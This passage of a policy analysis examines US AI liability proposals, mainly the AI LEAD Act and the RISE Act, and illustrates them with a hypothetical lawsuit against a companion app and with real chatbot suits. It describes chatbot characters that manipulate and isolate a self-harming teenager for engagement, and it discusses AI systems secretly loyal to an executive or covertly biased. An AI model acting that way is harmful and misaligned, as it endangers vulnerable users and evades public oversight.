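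A court can also hold a deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. The deployer may then seek reimbursement from the developer, including legal fees, but an insolvent developer will rarely be able to pay. A small business that used a free model from a bankrupt startup could therefore end up strictly liable for the model's defects. If the developer is a party to the case and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the deployer on request, unless the deployer modified or misused the product.

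The bill's rule on shared fault contradicts itself. When both companies contributed to the harm, it makes each "jointly and severally" liable, but only for the portion its own conduct caused. Under joint and several liability, the claimant could collect her full damages from either company. If each company owed only its own portion, she would bear part of the loss when one couldn't pay.

The bill's definitions of deployer and developer are also too broad. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot is one. A developer includes anyone who "owns" an AI system for personal use. Taken literally, that would make the owner of a robot vacuum strictly liable for its defects. The drafters presumably meant the owner of the rights to the software. The bill exempts deployers from liability based only on ownership or use, but the exemption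 covers those that license a product and doesn't mention those that buy one.

### Who could sue, and for what

Section 301 allows suits by the U.S. Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals or their legal representatives, and classes of individuals. The omission of companies is odd, because the bill defines "claimant" to include corporations, the titles of its liability sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its findings mention small businesses. If a bakery company's AI ordering system bought far more flour than the company needed, the company would have to rely on state law. An attorney general would have trouble recovering the money for the company, since the bill provides for compensation "on behalf of individuals".

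Courts could award compensation and lawyers' fees. Fee awards matter because each side pays its own lawyers in most American lawsuits, and a case that needs expert testimony about a model's training can cost more than the plaintiff could recover in compensation. Courts could also issue injunctions, such as an order to change or withdraw a product. They could impose civil penalties in cases brought by the U.S. Attorney General, but the bill sets no amount, maximum or method of calculation. The list of remedies does not mention punitive damages.

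The bill would make a contract term unenforceable if it waives a right, rules out a court or a procedure, or unreasonably limits liability. This applies to developers' contracts with deployers and to the terms and conditions for an AI system. The sponsors' section-by-section summary, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes those terms and conditions as contracts with consumers. A developer and a hospital could still agree on a reasonable cap on damages, but the bill gives no guidance on what is reasonable.

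The likely targets are clauses that send disputes to private arbitration or forbid class actions. But the bill never mentions arbitration, and the Supreme Court has usually wanted a clear sign from Congress before letting another statute override the Federal Arbitration Act. Developers would probably litigate this question early, because winning would keep many cases out of court.

An individual has four years to sue, starting when she discovers, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For a minor, the period doesn't start until she turns 18. The bill sets no outer limit on how long after a product's release someone may sue.

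### Parents sue over a companion chatbot

Suppose a company runs a companion app, where users talk with AI characters, and advertises it as "safe for ages 13 and up". A 14-year-old girl talks with one character every night for four months. When she writes that she wants to hurt herself, the character stays in role, tells her that nobody else understands her, and asks her to keep their conversations secret. She stops seeing her friends. She then injures herself badly and spends three weeks in a hospital, which costs her parents $80,000. The app's terms require arbitration and limit damages to $100.

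Her parents could sue in federal court on her behalf, and could probably add a claim for their own losses. If the ban on waivers held, the company couldn't use its terms to force them into arbitration or limit their compensation to $100. They also wouldn't have to argue first that the app is a product, as families suing under state law often do.

To prove careless design, the parents would ask for the company's records, which might show that it had fine-tuned its characters to keep users talking as long as possible. As an alternative design, they could propose a character that drops its role when a user mentions self-harm, gives the user a crisis number and alerts a parent. The company would struggle to call this impractical if other companion apps already did it. The parents might also argue that an app offering children a secretive artificial friend is manifestly unreasonable. The company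 would respond with testimony from lonely teenagers it had helped, so the parents would be wise to have the alternative design ready.

The company's strongest defense would be to dispute causation, perhaps by showing that the girl had been depressed before she downloaded the app. The inference from circumstances would not help her parents much, because teenagers hurt themselves for many reasons and such an injury does not ordinarily result from a defective product. Her parents would have to rely on the transcripts, her medical history and expert testimony.

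On the warning claim, complaints from other families could show that the company knew of the danger. A notice that the app's characters were artificial and sometimes made mistakes wouldn't have warned anyone about isolation or self-harm. The presumption about minors would make it hard for the company to argue that the risk was obvious. The parents would also need to show that a better warning would have changed what happened. They could testify that they would have deleted the app, but that would be less convincing if they had ignored other warnings about it.

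The warranty claim would depend on the words "safe for ages 13 and up". The parents wouldn't have to prove carelessness or propose an alternative design. The company would argue that the phrase was a general opinion, or that it referred to the absence of sexual content. Most courts would find a slogan such as "a friend who cares" too vague to be a warranty.

Under strict liability, the parents would argue that a character that isolates a suicidal child is defective and unreasonably dangerous. The company could not defend itself by showing that it had tested the app thoroughly. If the girl had lied about her age, her parents could argue that this was foreseeable misuse, since children often do. The judge would first have to decide what "defective" means and whether the parents had to show an alternative design for this claim too.

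The company might also raise Section 230 as a defense. The bill's text does not clearly foreclose that defense, because it does not amend Section 230, which has no exception for product liability claims. The parents would therefore still have to argue that the company had helped to create the harmful messages. According to the National Law Review article, however, classifying AI systems as products forecloses the Section 230 defense.

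Suppose the app company had rented its model from a larger developer and later gone bankrupt. The app company would be both a developer, because it designed the app, and a deployer of the model. The parents could sue the larger developer, but they would have to prove that the model itself was defective or carelessly designed. The bill allows a deployer to be held liable in place of a missing developer, but it has no rule for the reverse case, in which the company closest to the user is bankrupt and the larger developer could pay.

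The girl could sue for herself until she turned 22. Her parents would have four years to bring their own claim, counted from when they learned, or should have learned, that the app had contributed to her injury.

### State law, past harm and foreign developers

The bill would let states pass or enforce stronger protections if they fit its principles of "harm prevention, accountability, and transparency". A state could, for example, let the girl's parents recover without proof of an alternative design. Other federal proposals would instead limit state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would suspend state laws temporarily. Stan reported that the Senate negotiators' draft in September 2026 would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws.

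The AI LEAD Act would apply to every suit filed after its enactment, even if the harm and the conduct that caused it came earlier. Opponents object to this retroactivity, which raises questions of fairness and due process. The four-year limit would exclude many old claims, but people who were minors at the time, or who only recently learned what caused the harm, could still sue over older harms.

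Before making an AI system available in the United States, a foreign developer would have to name an agent there to receive legal papers. The Attorney General would publish a list of agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that hadn't named one. This is the bill's only condition for release, and it involves no check on safety. The requirement would help claimants begin a lawsuit, but they might still struggle to collect a judgment from a company with no American assets.

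The bill defines an AI system so broadly that the rule would apply to a student in Lisbon who posted a free calorie-counting app. It also requires the agent to be a "permanent resident of the United States". In immigration law that phrase means a noncitizen with a green card, so a literal reading would exclude American citizens and the companies that many businesses hire as agents. The drafters surely meant someone who lives in the country.

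### Senator Blackburn's draft

The bill's liability rules advanced furthest as part of a larger proposal. In December 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published an outline of a federal AI law. Its section on suits against developers used wording close to Durbin and Hawley's summary of their own bill. A full draft followed on 18 March 2026. It is called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, an acronym for a title that begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate*.

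Title VII of the 291-page draft used nearly the same section headings as the AI LEAD Act, from developer liability to the registry of foreign developers' agents. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) described the draft as creating its liability framework "via the AI LEAD Act". According to Barnes & Thornburg, the draft included the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs and the ban on unreasonable limits to liability.

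Senator Marsha Blackburn seems to have left out the provision on past harm. Title VII had no sections on findings or an effective date, and her office wrote in its March summary that the Act would take effect 180 days after enactment unless it provided otherwise. Courts generally presume that a new law does not impose liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. That presumption would probably have protected developers from suits over earlier events.

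Other parts of the draft would have strengthened the liability rules. The draft would have repealed Section 230 two years after enactment, so the app company in the example would have lost that defense. It would also have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set minimum safeguards for chatbots. If Title VII kept the AI LEAD Act's rule on regulatory violations, a chatbot without those safeguards would have counted as defective in a private lawsuit.

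The draft would also have required developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation program and meet its requirements before deploying a system. Refusing could have cost them at least $1 million a day, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Like Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 outline, Blackburn's plan combined lawsuits with checks before release.

Blackburn had worked on the text with the White House while running for governor of Tennessee, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). But the administration's framework, released two days after her draft, recommended no new regulatory bodies and called for light regulation. In April, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) attacked the draft as a threat to American technological leadership. Later that month, Blackburn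 publicized a long list of supporters, including the AI safety group Encode. The proposal was still a discussion draft then, according to Clarksville Online's *Senator Marsha Blackburn Highlights Growing Support for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), and it seems to have remained one.

### The bill's own record

The AI LEAD Act attracted more support in the Senate than the RISE Act, which had no cosponsors. Hawley cosponsored it from the start. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, joined on 18 March 2026, and Blackburn joined the next day, according to U.S. Senate cosponsorship records. Including Durbin, the bill's five backers were two Democrats, two Republicans and an independent. But as of late June, the last action in Senate records was the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

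In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. Leake & Andersson thought it was unclear whether his administration would support the AI LEAD Act or see it as a burden.

By the autumn of 2026, the Senate was discussing other approaches to liability, some of which resembled the AI LEAD Act's. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that negotiators wanted to make companies responsible for designing safe products and to give federal courts a role.

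Hawley also proposed a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported its introduction on 1 October. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. At a hearing the day before, Hawley said of AI agents that "they're a product", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported. The AI LEAD Act rests on the same premise, but the newer bill would require proof of what the developer knew or should have known about the agent.

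The AI LEAD Act will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Durbin did not run for reelection in 2026 and leaves the Senate that day, so another senator would have to reintroduce it. Hawley, Welch and King will all still be in office.

### The two bills compared

Under the RISE Act, the patient whose scan software missed a faint tumor might be unable to recover damages from anyone. The AI LEAD Act would let her sue the developer in federal court, and the judge would normally dismiss the hospital from the case if the developer could pay. She could still lose if no reasonable alternative design would have found the tumor. If Congress passed both bills as written, a court would have to decide whether the RISE Act's immunity blocked her federal claim.

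| | RISE Act (S. 2081) | AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Errors by AI products that licensed professionals use to serve clients | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm from almost any software |
| Who is protected | Developers, from negligence and strict liability claims but not from claims of recklessness or willful misconduct | Individuals whom an AI system harms, and most deployers when the developer can pay |
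| Effect of compliance | A developer that publishes its documents, warns professionals and keeps both current is immune | Obeying a safety rule helps the defense but doesn't guarantee success; breaking one makes the product defective |
| State law | Displaced where the immunity applies | Remains unless it conflicts with the bill, and states may be stricter |
| Enforcement | No agency checks the documents; a judge examines them if a developer claims immunity | Individuals, classes and attorneys general sue in federal court; the U.S. Attorney General can also seek civil penalties |

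## Who accepted the RISE Act's bargain, and who did not

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how advanced AI may develop, had advised Senator Lummis's office on the RISE Act. Daniel Kokotajlo, its policy lead and a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote on X that his team "tentatively endorse[s]" the bill, according to VentureBeat. Lummis had presented the bill's disclosures as a help to doctors, lawyers and their clients, while the AI Futures Project wanted them to show outsiders what companies were instructing their most powerful systems to do.

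### Why the AI Futures Project wanted public specifications

The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* begins with an incident in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered unrelated questions with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's system prompt. The paper argues that the prompt is the easiest place to bias a chatbot, and that nobody could use it that way unnoticed if the public could read it.

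The Grok case supports this argument less firmly than it first appears to. The account of the offending instruction came from Grok, which could have made it up. The group also acknowledged that the instruction might have entered through a peripheral tool, in which case a public prompt would not have revealed it. The RISE Act's loose definition of a specification would cover such a case, but a narrower one might miss the kind of tampering that worried the bill's advisers.

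A company with a careful plan to sway public opinion could train the bias into the model instead of using the prompt. The effect would be subtler, and a rule about prompts would not cover it. The group therefore also wanted companies to publish the document that sets out the values they try to train into a model, though it thought publishing the whole training process would be impractical. The RISE Act goes somewhat further than that request because it also covers the guidance for human raters.

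The group worried more that powerful AI systems might secretly serve a few people. In its war games, factions often fight for control of superintelligent systems, and the outcome sometimes depends on the wording of the specification. One version might require a system to obey the company's chief executive even when his orders conflict with its ethical rules, while another might require it to follow the company only on business matters, through normal procedures and within the law. If the specification were public, people could object to the first version before the system became too powerful to correct.

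A dishonest company could publish one specification and train its model on another. The AI Futures Project expected ordinary corporate law to deter most companies from lying, and wanted legal protection for employees who reported a secret specification. The RISE Act has no such protection, and a developer that published a false specification would lose its immunity only if someone found out.

The incentive also fits this purpose poorly. A company whose chatbot steered voters on a social network might have few doctors or lawyers among its customers, so it would have little reason to want the immunity. A company hiding its AI's loyalty to its chief executive would have a strong reason to decline it.

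### Kokotajlo's three reservations

Kokotajlo raised the last of these problems himself. A company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, which would limit the gains in the riskiest cases. The bill's text allows companies to make that choice.

Customers might narrow the loophole. A medical software company that wanted immunity would probably need the specification of the general-purpose model its tool was built on. It could press the model's developer to publish the specification, or buy from a competitor that already had. The pressure on the largest developers would depend on how much the professional market was worth to them.

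His second reservation concerned the 30-day window. The bill's text allows 30 days only for updates and requires the first documents before release, so VentureBeat wasn't quite right to describe the window as a delay between a release and the required disclosure.

The objection still applies to updates. If someone slipped an instruction into a chatbot's prompt on Monday and removed it on Thursday, the developer could argue that it never had to disclose the change, despite its duty to maintain the documents "continuously". A 30-day delay makes more sense for a newly discovered weakness, since the developer can fix it before attackers read about it. The bill could have kept the delay for weaknesses and required immediate publication of prompt changes.

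Kokotajlo also feared that companies would black out too much and call it intellectual property. He suggested making them explain why each redaction served the public interest. The bill's test is instead whether the text is a trade secret unrelated to safety. It requires a written justification but doesn't specify who should receive it, so the requirement would not restrain a company much.

The RISE Act is stricter than its advisers wanted in one respect. The AI Futures Project accepted that some safety material should stay secret, such as a list of the most dangerous bomb-making techniques that a model must never reveal, and would have let a company redact it if the company explained why and outside experts vouched for the contents. The bill has no such exception. Congress could add one, but it would also give companies a new excuse to redact, so it would be safe only if someone outside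 the company could check the hidden text.

### The objection that nobody would check

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, praised parts of the RISE Act but did not endorse it. The group warned that model cards without outside audits could give a false sense of security.

A model card could mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a company reports that its software finds 95 percent of tumors, but tested it only on scans from one well-equipped hospital. A rural clinic with older machines might trust the figure and get much worse results. If the company's competitors all tested their products the same way, the card would still meet the bill's standard.

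Today the clinic's patients could sue the company for negligence, and their lawyers could demand the test records. The immunity would block most such claims, and outsiders have few other chances to examine a developer's figures. ARI's objection is therefore stronger against the RISE Act than against a law that only required model cards. It is weaker for medical software, which the Food and Drug Administration would still review.

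In August 2026, ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposed that the federal government also hold developers' published safety frameworks to minimum standards and arrange independent assurance that they comply.

Other critics object to the breadth of any such immunity. The Institute for Family Studies opposes immunity for AI companies in general, whatever they publish in return. Lummis accurately denied that she was offering "blanket immunity," since the bill covers only professional services. Within those services, however, it would protect careless developers, and most claims against developers would allege carelessness. A narrower bill could have protected developers only from strict liability, or only when a professional had ignored a clear warning.

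The Tech Justice Law Project, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Public Citizen, which advocate for consumers and people harmed by technology, do not seem to have taken public positions on the RISE Act.

### What companies published without immunity

The bargain makes sense only if immunity would lead companies to release documents the public could not otherwise get. The AI Futures Project counted at least two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had already more or less released their specifications, and found the documents reassuringly dull.

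Fewer developers had published their system prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited Anthropic and xAI with releasing them, and gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta no credit for their most advanced systems. Anthropic also kept a change log, which listed four updates to the prompt for Sonnet 3.5. But the published version left out descriptions of the tools the model could use. These descriptions tell the model what actions it can take, such as searching the web or running code, and the RISE Act would require a developer to publish them.

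xAI's openness had exceptions. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, relayed an anonymous user's report that the company's $300-a-month model refused to show its prompt. The author, a programmer who follows such disclosures closely, wrote the following April that Anthropic was the only major lab that published the prompts of its chat systems (Willison (2026) traced its archive back to July 2024). That conflicts with the Future of Life Institute's finding five months earlier. xAI may have stopped publishing in the meantime, or the two may have counted differently. A company that publishes voluntarily can stop whenever it likes, whereas a company relying on the RISE Act would lose its protection if it stopped.

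The voluntary disclosures also cover the wrong products for Lummis's purpose. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its own chat service, not to the interface other companies use to build on its models. A legal research company using that interface would write its own system prompt, and lawyers relying on the tool would learn nothing about that prompt from Anthropic's website. The RISE Act would give the company a reason to publish it. This may be the bill's most useful disclosure for lawyers and doctors, although it would do little for people worried about superintelligence.

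The bill offers all these companies the same immunity, but they would have had to disclose different new material to get it. Anthropic would have had to publish mainly tool descriptions and instructions to raters. Google or Meta would have had to publish prompts they had kept secret, and many makers of professional software perhaps their first public documents of this kind.

### What state laws require

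By 2026, states had required the largest developers to make some disclosures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Its examples include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is separate from Lummis's RISE Act. Neither state offered immunity in return.

The New York legislature's June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have required companies to follow their own safety protocols as well as publish them, and barred them from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The state attorney general could have sought penalties. The bill's authors said it applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train advanced models. The Center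 for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* (2025) explained that the governor could still negotiate changes before signing. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

A safety framework and a model specification serve different purposes. The framework might explain how a company tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and what the company will do if it could. The specification might tell the model how to respond when a nurse asks about a drug dose. A radiologist would find little in the framework to help her decide whether to trust a scan. The state laws also don't cover the small software companies that make many professional tools.

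Lummis's bargain would still have secured disclosures in 2026 that companies did not have to make. Fist, Khan and colleagues, most of them from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies disclosed model behavior specifications only voluntarily, if at all. They reviewed federal bills on safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers and concluded that Congress would need new legislation to make specifications compulsory. They recommended a mandate and did not propose immunity in exchange.

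### Compulsory specifications without immunity

*Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) had already proposed a mandate of that kind. The draft federal statute would require specifications from companies averaging at least 25 million monthly American users, if minors might foreseeably use their products. It would also cover any language model designed primarily for children, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it.

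Ball also preferred courts to licensing. His draft states that tort law is better suited than "static regulations or licensure" to a fast-changing technology. But he would leave developers open to ordinary tort claims, and the specifications he would require would be more informative than Lummis's in some ways. A company would have to explain which instructions take priority when its own rules conflict with a user's request, and keep a public archive of old versions with reasons for each change.

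The draft would also address much of what troubled Kokotajlo. Large companies could not opt out, and they would have to update the specification before a material change in features or intended use, rather than up to a month afterward. They could redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they would have to explain why and keep an unredacted copy for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions.

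In exchange, Ball offered the industry a different benefit, a three-year bar on new state duties for developers over pricing algorithms, discrimination, mental health or disclosure. The bar on disclosure duties would probably displace parts of laws like SB 53. In place of the state rules, the draft would require a federal safety framework from developers that had spent at least $1 billion on advanced AI research over three years. Injured patients would keep their right to sue.

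If Congress passed a mandate like this, the RISE Act would bring much less new disclosure in return for immunity. A chatbot company that already had to publish its specification would need to add only its prompts, its rater instructions and its warnings to professionals, while patients and clients would still give up their negligence claims. Immunity in return for disclosure would be easier to defend for specialist tools, which the mandate would not cover. The exchange might also be easier to pass or enforce than a mandate, because a company could attack a legal duty to publish as compelled speech but would struggle to say the same of terms it had chosen to accept.

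### Shields in California and Illinois

State legislators have considered granting immunity in exchange for more than paperwork. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let private organizations certify AI models and broadly protected the owners of certified models from claims for personal injury or property damage. The certifiers would have provided the outside check that the RISE Act lacks. But Material Tech's *Who's liable for AI harms* pointed out that this protection would remove companies' main incentive to make their systems safe before release, so safety would depend almost entirely on the certifiers' judgment. The version signed in 2026 may not have kept that protection.

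In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with over $100 million worth of computing.

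To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release and publish a report on its tests. The developer also could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol would summarize the developer's procedures and would not have to meet a minimum safety standard. The developer could redact trade secrets and any other "proprietary information", a much looser rule than the RISE Act's. A developer with such a protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models.

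The two shields cover nearly opposite harms. The RISE Act would protect a developer whose software misled a radiologist about one patient, but would not change existing law for a disaster with no professional involved. SB 3444 would protect the developer in the disaster but not against the patient's claim. It would also create a perverse threshold. If a company's carelessness helped someone build a chemical weapon that killed or seriously injured 99 people and caused less than $1 billion in property damage, the victims could still sue for negligence, but if there were 100 victims, the shield would cover the company.

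*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", which overstated its scope, since developers would remain liable for reckless conduct and for smaller harms. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable when their models seriously harmed children.

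Two law professors criticized the terms of the exchange. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law doesn't usually consider a company's state of mind when it engages in highly dangerous activities, so protecting everything short of recklessness set the bar very low. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to expand AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a weak requirement. Part of his criticism also applies to the RISE Act, which has the same recklessness exception. But the RISE Act would require fuller documents, and its immunity would not focus on mass casualties.

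By mid-May, OpenAI had stopped supporting the safe harbor in Illinois's SB3444. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate so in written testimony, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. The bill's committee deadline had already moved several times, and on 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee. It was still there in June, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record.

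The Illinois legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, with support from both parties. It requires independent audits of the largest developers' safety practices, whereas California and New York rely on companies' own reports, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker said he planned to sign it. The legislature thus rejected the trade of immunity for disclosure and chose the outside check that ARI had found missing from the RISE Act.

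## The case for product liability

The Tech Justice Law Project and eleven other organizations endorsed the AI LEAD Act as soon as Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced it. The project's lawyers represent families who blame chatbots for their children's deaths, and they want courts to treat a chatbot the way they would treat a car or a crib. The project seems to have taken no public position on the RISE Act.

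### Why supporters trust lawsuits

A company has little financial reason to prevent an injury that somebody else pays for. Suppose a companion app could end a role-play whenever a user mentions suicide, but the change would cost $1 million a year in programming and lost subscriptions. A company that expects no lawsuits saves money by not making the change, but one that expects to pay $5 million a year for injuries the change would prevent will make it without waiting for an official to order it.

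The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2025) argued that this incentive need not harm an industry, since carmakers, electronics companies and makers of medical devices flourish even though injured customers can sue them. But federal safety agencies also regulate those three industries, and the riskiest medical devices need approval before sale, so the comparison shows that companies can succeed under product liability, not that liability alone is enough to keep their products safe.

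Supporters also prefer a general duty of care to detailed rules. NCOSE welcomed the bill's lack of instructions on how to make a chatbot safe, because the right method could change as the technology does. A rule written in 2025 might have required a filter for certain words, and companies could have kept using it long after better methods existed. Under a duty of reasonable care, a jury could ask what a careful company would have done at the time. This flexibility also creates uncertainty, because two juries could disagree about the same chatbot.

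Much of the support for the AI LEAD Act comes from regret about social media. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led AI safety group, called it "a critical mistake" to have shielded social media companies from "all accountability" under Section 230. He said the bill would prevent the same companies from repeating the mistakes of social media with AI.

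Billen overstated the protection. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users (SCOCAblog, *The platform is the product*). By October, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Billen's argument is stronger as a complaint about delay, because the verdict came about 20 years after Facebook opened to the general public. But the AI LEAD Act leaves Section 230 in place, so it could not ensure that AI companies would be held accountable for their products any sooner.

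### The twelve endorsers

| Kind of organization | Endorsers | What they emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers for people harmed by technology | Tech Justice Law Project, Social Media Victims Law Center | Safety during design; protection of children from dangerous platforms |
| Trial lawyers' association | American Association for Justice | A hearing before a judge and jury |
| Child-safety and parents' groups | Fairplay for Kids, National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Parents RISE!, ParentsSOS | Fairplay and the National Center spoke of harm to children; the release quotes neither parents' group |
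| Youth-led AI safety group | Encode | The lesson of Section 230 |
| AI company | Bria AI | Clear standards for responsible development |
| Other advocacy groups | Issue One (political reform), Transparency Coalition (AI disclosure), The Human Line Project (people whose chatbot use damaged their mental health) | Issue One and the Transparency Coalition argued that existing principles of liability should apply to AI |

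The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) said the bill "builds from" the testimony of its clients, parents who described how chatbots had manipulated their children. Three parents had testified at the Senate hearing where Durbin previewed the bill. Meetali Jain, the group's director, argued that strong product liability law makes companies think about safety while designing a product, as well as after it fails.

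Bria AI, which sells image-generation models, supported the bill. Its strategy chief, Vered Horesh, said the bill's greatest value lay in "moving beyond punishment after the fact" by creating clear standards for developers. But the bill contains no such standards, and its sponsors advertised that it prescribed no development steps. Companies would have to infer the standards from court decisions made after the fact.

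The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology design, praised the bill but is not among the twelve. In *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, the group said it had long wanted the law to treat "high-risk" AI systems as products. The bill goes much further, covering nearly all software.

It is unclear whether the Center helped shape the bill. It said it looked forward to "working further" with Durbin and Hawley, which suggests earlier contact, but it did not claim to have drafted or advised on the text. The Tech Justice Law Project made a clearer claim of influence, but that claim was about its clients' testimony.

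Several endorsers had a financial or professional interest in more lawsuits. The American Association for Justice represents injury lawyers, although its chief executive, Linda Lipsen, spoke only of justice for victims. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of what the client recovers, often about a third, and the bill's provision for lawyers' fees would give them another reason to sue.

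Two endorsers were themselves suing AI companies. The Social Media Victims Law Center represented the plaintiffs in five cases that Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026). *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (IT-Online, 2026) reported that the Tech Justice Law Project, by then called Tech Justice Law, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October, one of them with the Center. The AI LEAD Act would cover past injuries in any suit filed after enactment, so it could bring both groups new cases. That is a reason to check what they say about the law, though they also know better than most people the obstacles families face in these lawsuits.

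### Children, consumers and catastrophe

None of the twelve endorsers argued in the statements they released with the bill that it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Issue One came closest when its vice president, Alix Fraser, called liability essential to making products that are "safe for kids, our national security, and our democracy", but he gave no example of a national security danger that a lawsuit would prevent.

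Encode's omission is more surprising. Its *Our values and priorities* warns of catastrophe "through deliberate misuse or the loss of human control" and lists preventing it as a priority. Billen's statement on the AI LEAD Act mentioned cars, toys and pharmaceuticals. He may have chosen everyday examples because the senators were presenting the bill as protection for children. If Encode also thought the bill would make a catastrophe less likely, it did not say so in its endorsement.

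Groups concerned with catastrophes have argued for other kinds of liability. The Future of Life Institute, which had drafted a product liability statute for advanced AI, published a second model bill in July 2026 for the worst cases. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes proof of a defect as "a significant hurdle for potential plaintiffs" in product liability cases. Most claimants under the AI LEAD Act would still have to prove a defect.

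The Institute would remove it when a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Developers would be strictly liable for such an event and could not argue in their defense that the model had acted unexpectedly. The bill would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would exempt deployers. The Institute designed the bill for catastrophes and did not present it as support for Durbin and Hawley's.

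Deliberate attacks raise a further difficulty. In a statement to senators that did not concern this bill, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called liability "a critical tool" but warned that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI, including for biological and chemical weapons. According to Field, OpenAI responded to the suits over the Florida State University shooting by arguing that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. A developer could make the same argument after a terrorist attack. Under the AI LEAD Act, victims would still have to show that the developer's own failing, or a defect in its model, proximately caused their injuries.

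Hawley has applied the product argument to larger accidents. According to MeriTalk, he said at a September 2026 hearing that the makers of AI agents should be responsible if their agents crashed a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank. But he was promoting his newer bill on AI agents, and he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence.

Democrats also treated liability and catastrophic risk separately. On 7 October 2026, Representative Trahan released her draft on suing AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee unveiled a different framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026).

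### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Lawsuits over chatbots are the best evidence of what liability can do. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to one of the app's characters. Garcia alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). She also sued the company's two founders, Google, and its parent company, Alphabet.

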